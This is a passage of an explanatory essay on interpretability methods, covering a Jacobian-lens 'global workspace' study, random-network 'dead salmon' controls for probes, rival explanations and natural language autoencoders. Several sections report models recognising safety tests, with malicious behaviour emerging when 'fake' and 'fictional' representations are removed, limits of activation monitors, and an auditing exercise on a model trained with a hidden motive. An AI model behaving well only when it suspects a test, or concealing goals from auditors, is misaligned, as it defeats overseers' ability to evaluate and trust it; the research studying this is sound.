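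The percentages are not probabilities that the model suspected a test. Reading more than 50 tokens would have produced higher figures. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure missed suspicions that the model had written down. It also counted two of 50 real coding sessions as aware because it responded to their subject, which was designing evaluations.

None of these checks shows that suspecting a test changed what the model did. To say that Opus 4.6 refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test, the researchers would have to remove the suspicion and see whether the model still refrained.

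### Reading and intervening in the workspace study

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes an intervention of this kind. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a hypothetical shared store that makes a small part of the brain's information available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models.

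They began with a reading method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces then or later, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix, J. To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the reading. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", the readings included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", none of which appeared in its answer.

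This method identifies a state by its effects, as Shone and Dunlap did with the "John" neuron. But an average over 1,000 other prompts doesn't show what the state is doing in a particular prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. They measured how strongly an activation pointed towards each of two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They also removed the directions that the lens identified, and found that the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning.

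In some safety tests, the readings included "fake" and "fictional". Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This result links recognising a test to what the model does, which the audit's readings alone could not do. The reason for the change is still uncertain, because removing "fictional" might also remove information that helps the model behave well for other purposes. The experiment therefore needs a comparison with removing equally strong but unrelated representations.

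Gurnee and colleagues also used a reading to design a training method. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the readings. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement, which suggests that the model was using them.

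The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that discards groups of activations that had been corrupting the average. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

Lindsey thinks it has become more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, but reports that tools for translating activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Natural language autoencoders also need a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

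### Testing the method on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found voxels whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. They had tested so many voxels that some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar check. Researchers should run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If they repeat this with B random networks, and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

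p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none matches the trained network and about 0.05 if four do.

The paper applied this test to BERT, using probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer was their performance statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews.

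Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it was already available from the words themselves, and the random layers preserved it.

The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. This time the randomised model kept the learned word embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The probe could predict about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they added something to what was in the embeddings.

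How much this test matters depends on the purpose. A detector of negative reviews can work well on a random network, although a simple word count might do the same job with less computation. To support a claim that BERT has learned to compute sentiment, the detector must work better on BERT than on random networks. Interventions need the same check, since Sutter and colleagues matched random networks to algorithms by patching the networks.

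### Rival explanations and uncertainty

A trained network can also fit several explanations equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a version of the either-or network in which units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. We could explain the output by A alone, B alone, or both together. For each explanation, the network still gives the right output for every input if we set everything the explanation leaves out to 0. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple.

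Different interventions can distinguish the three explanations. When the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1. "B alone" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A alone" in the same way. Before running these tests, researchers should report that all three explanations fit rather than pick one.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between rival explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report how much their results vary with different data, random starting points and choices of method. A probe's accuracy or a patching score is an estimate from a limited sample, but researchers often report it as a single number.

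The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses instead of testing them. Much of the value of natural language autoencoders may come from such work. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive, then had an AI auditor examine it. With the autoencoders' descriptions, but without the model's training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. An auditor can make many wrong guesses without doing harm if it tests each one before reporting it.
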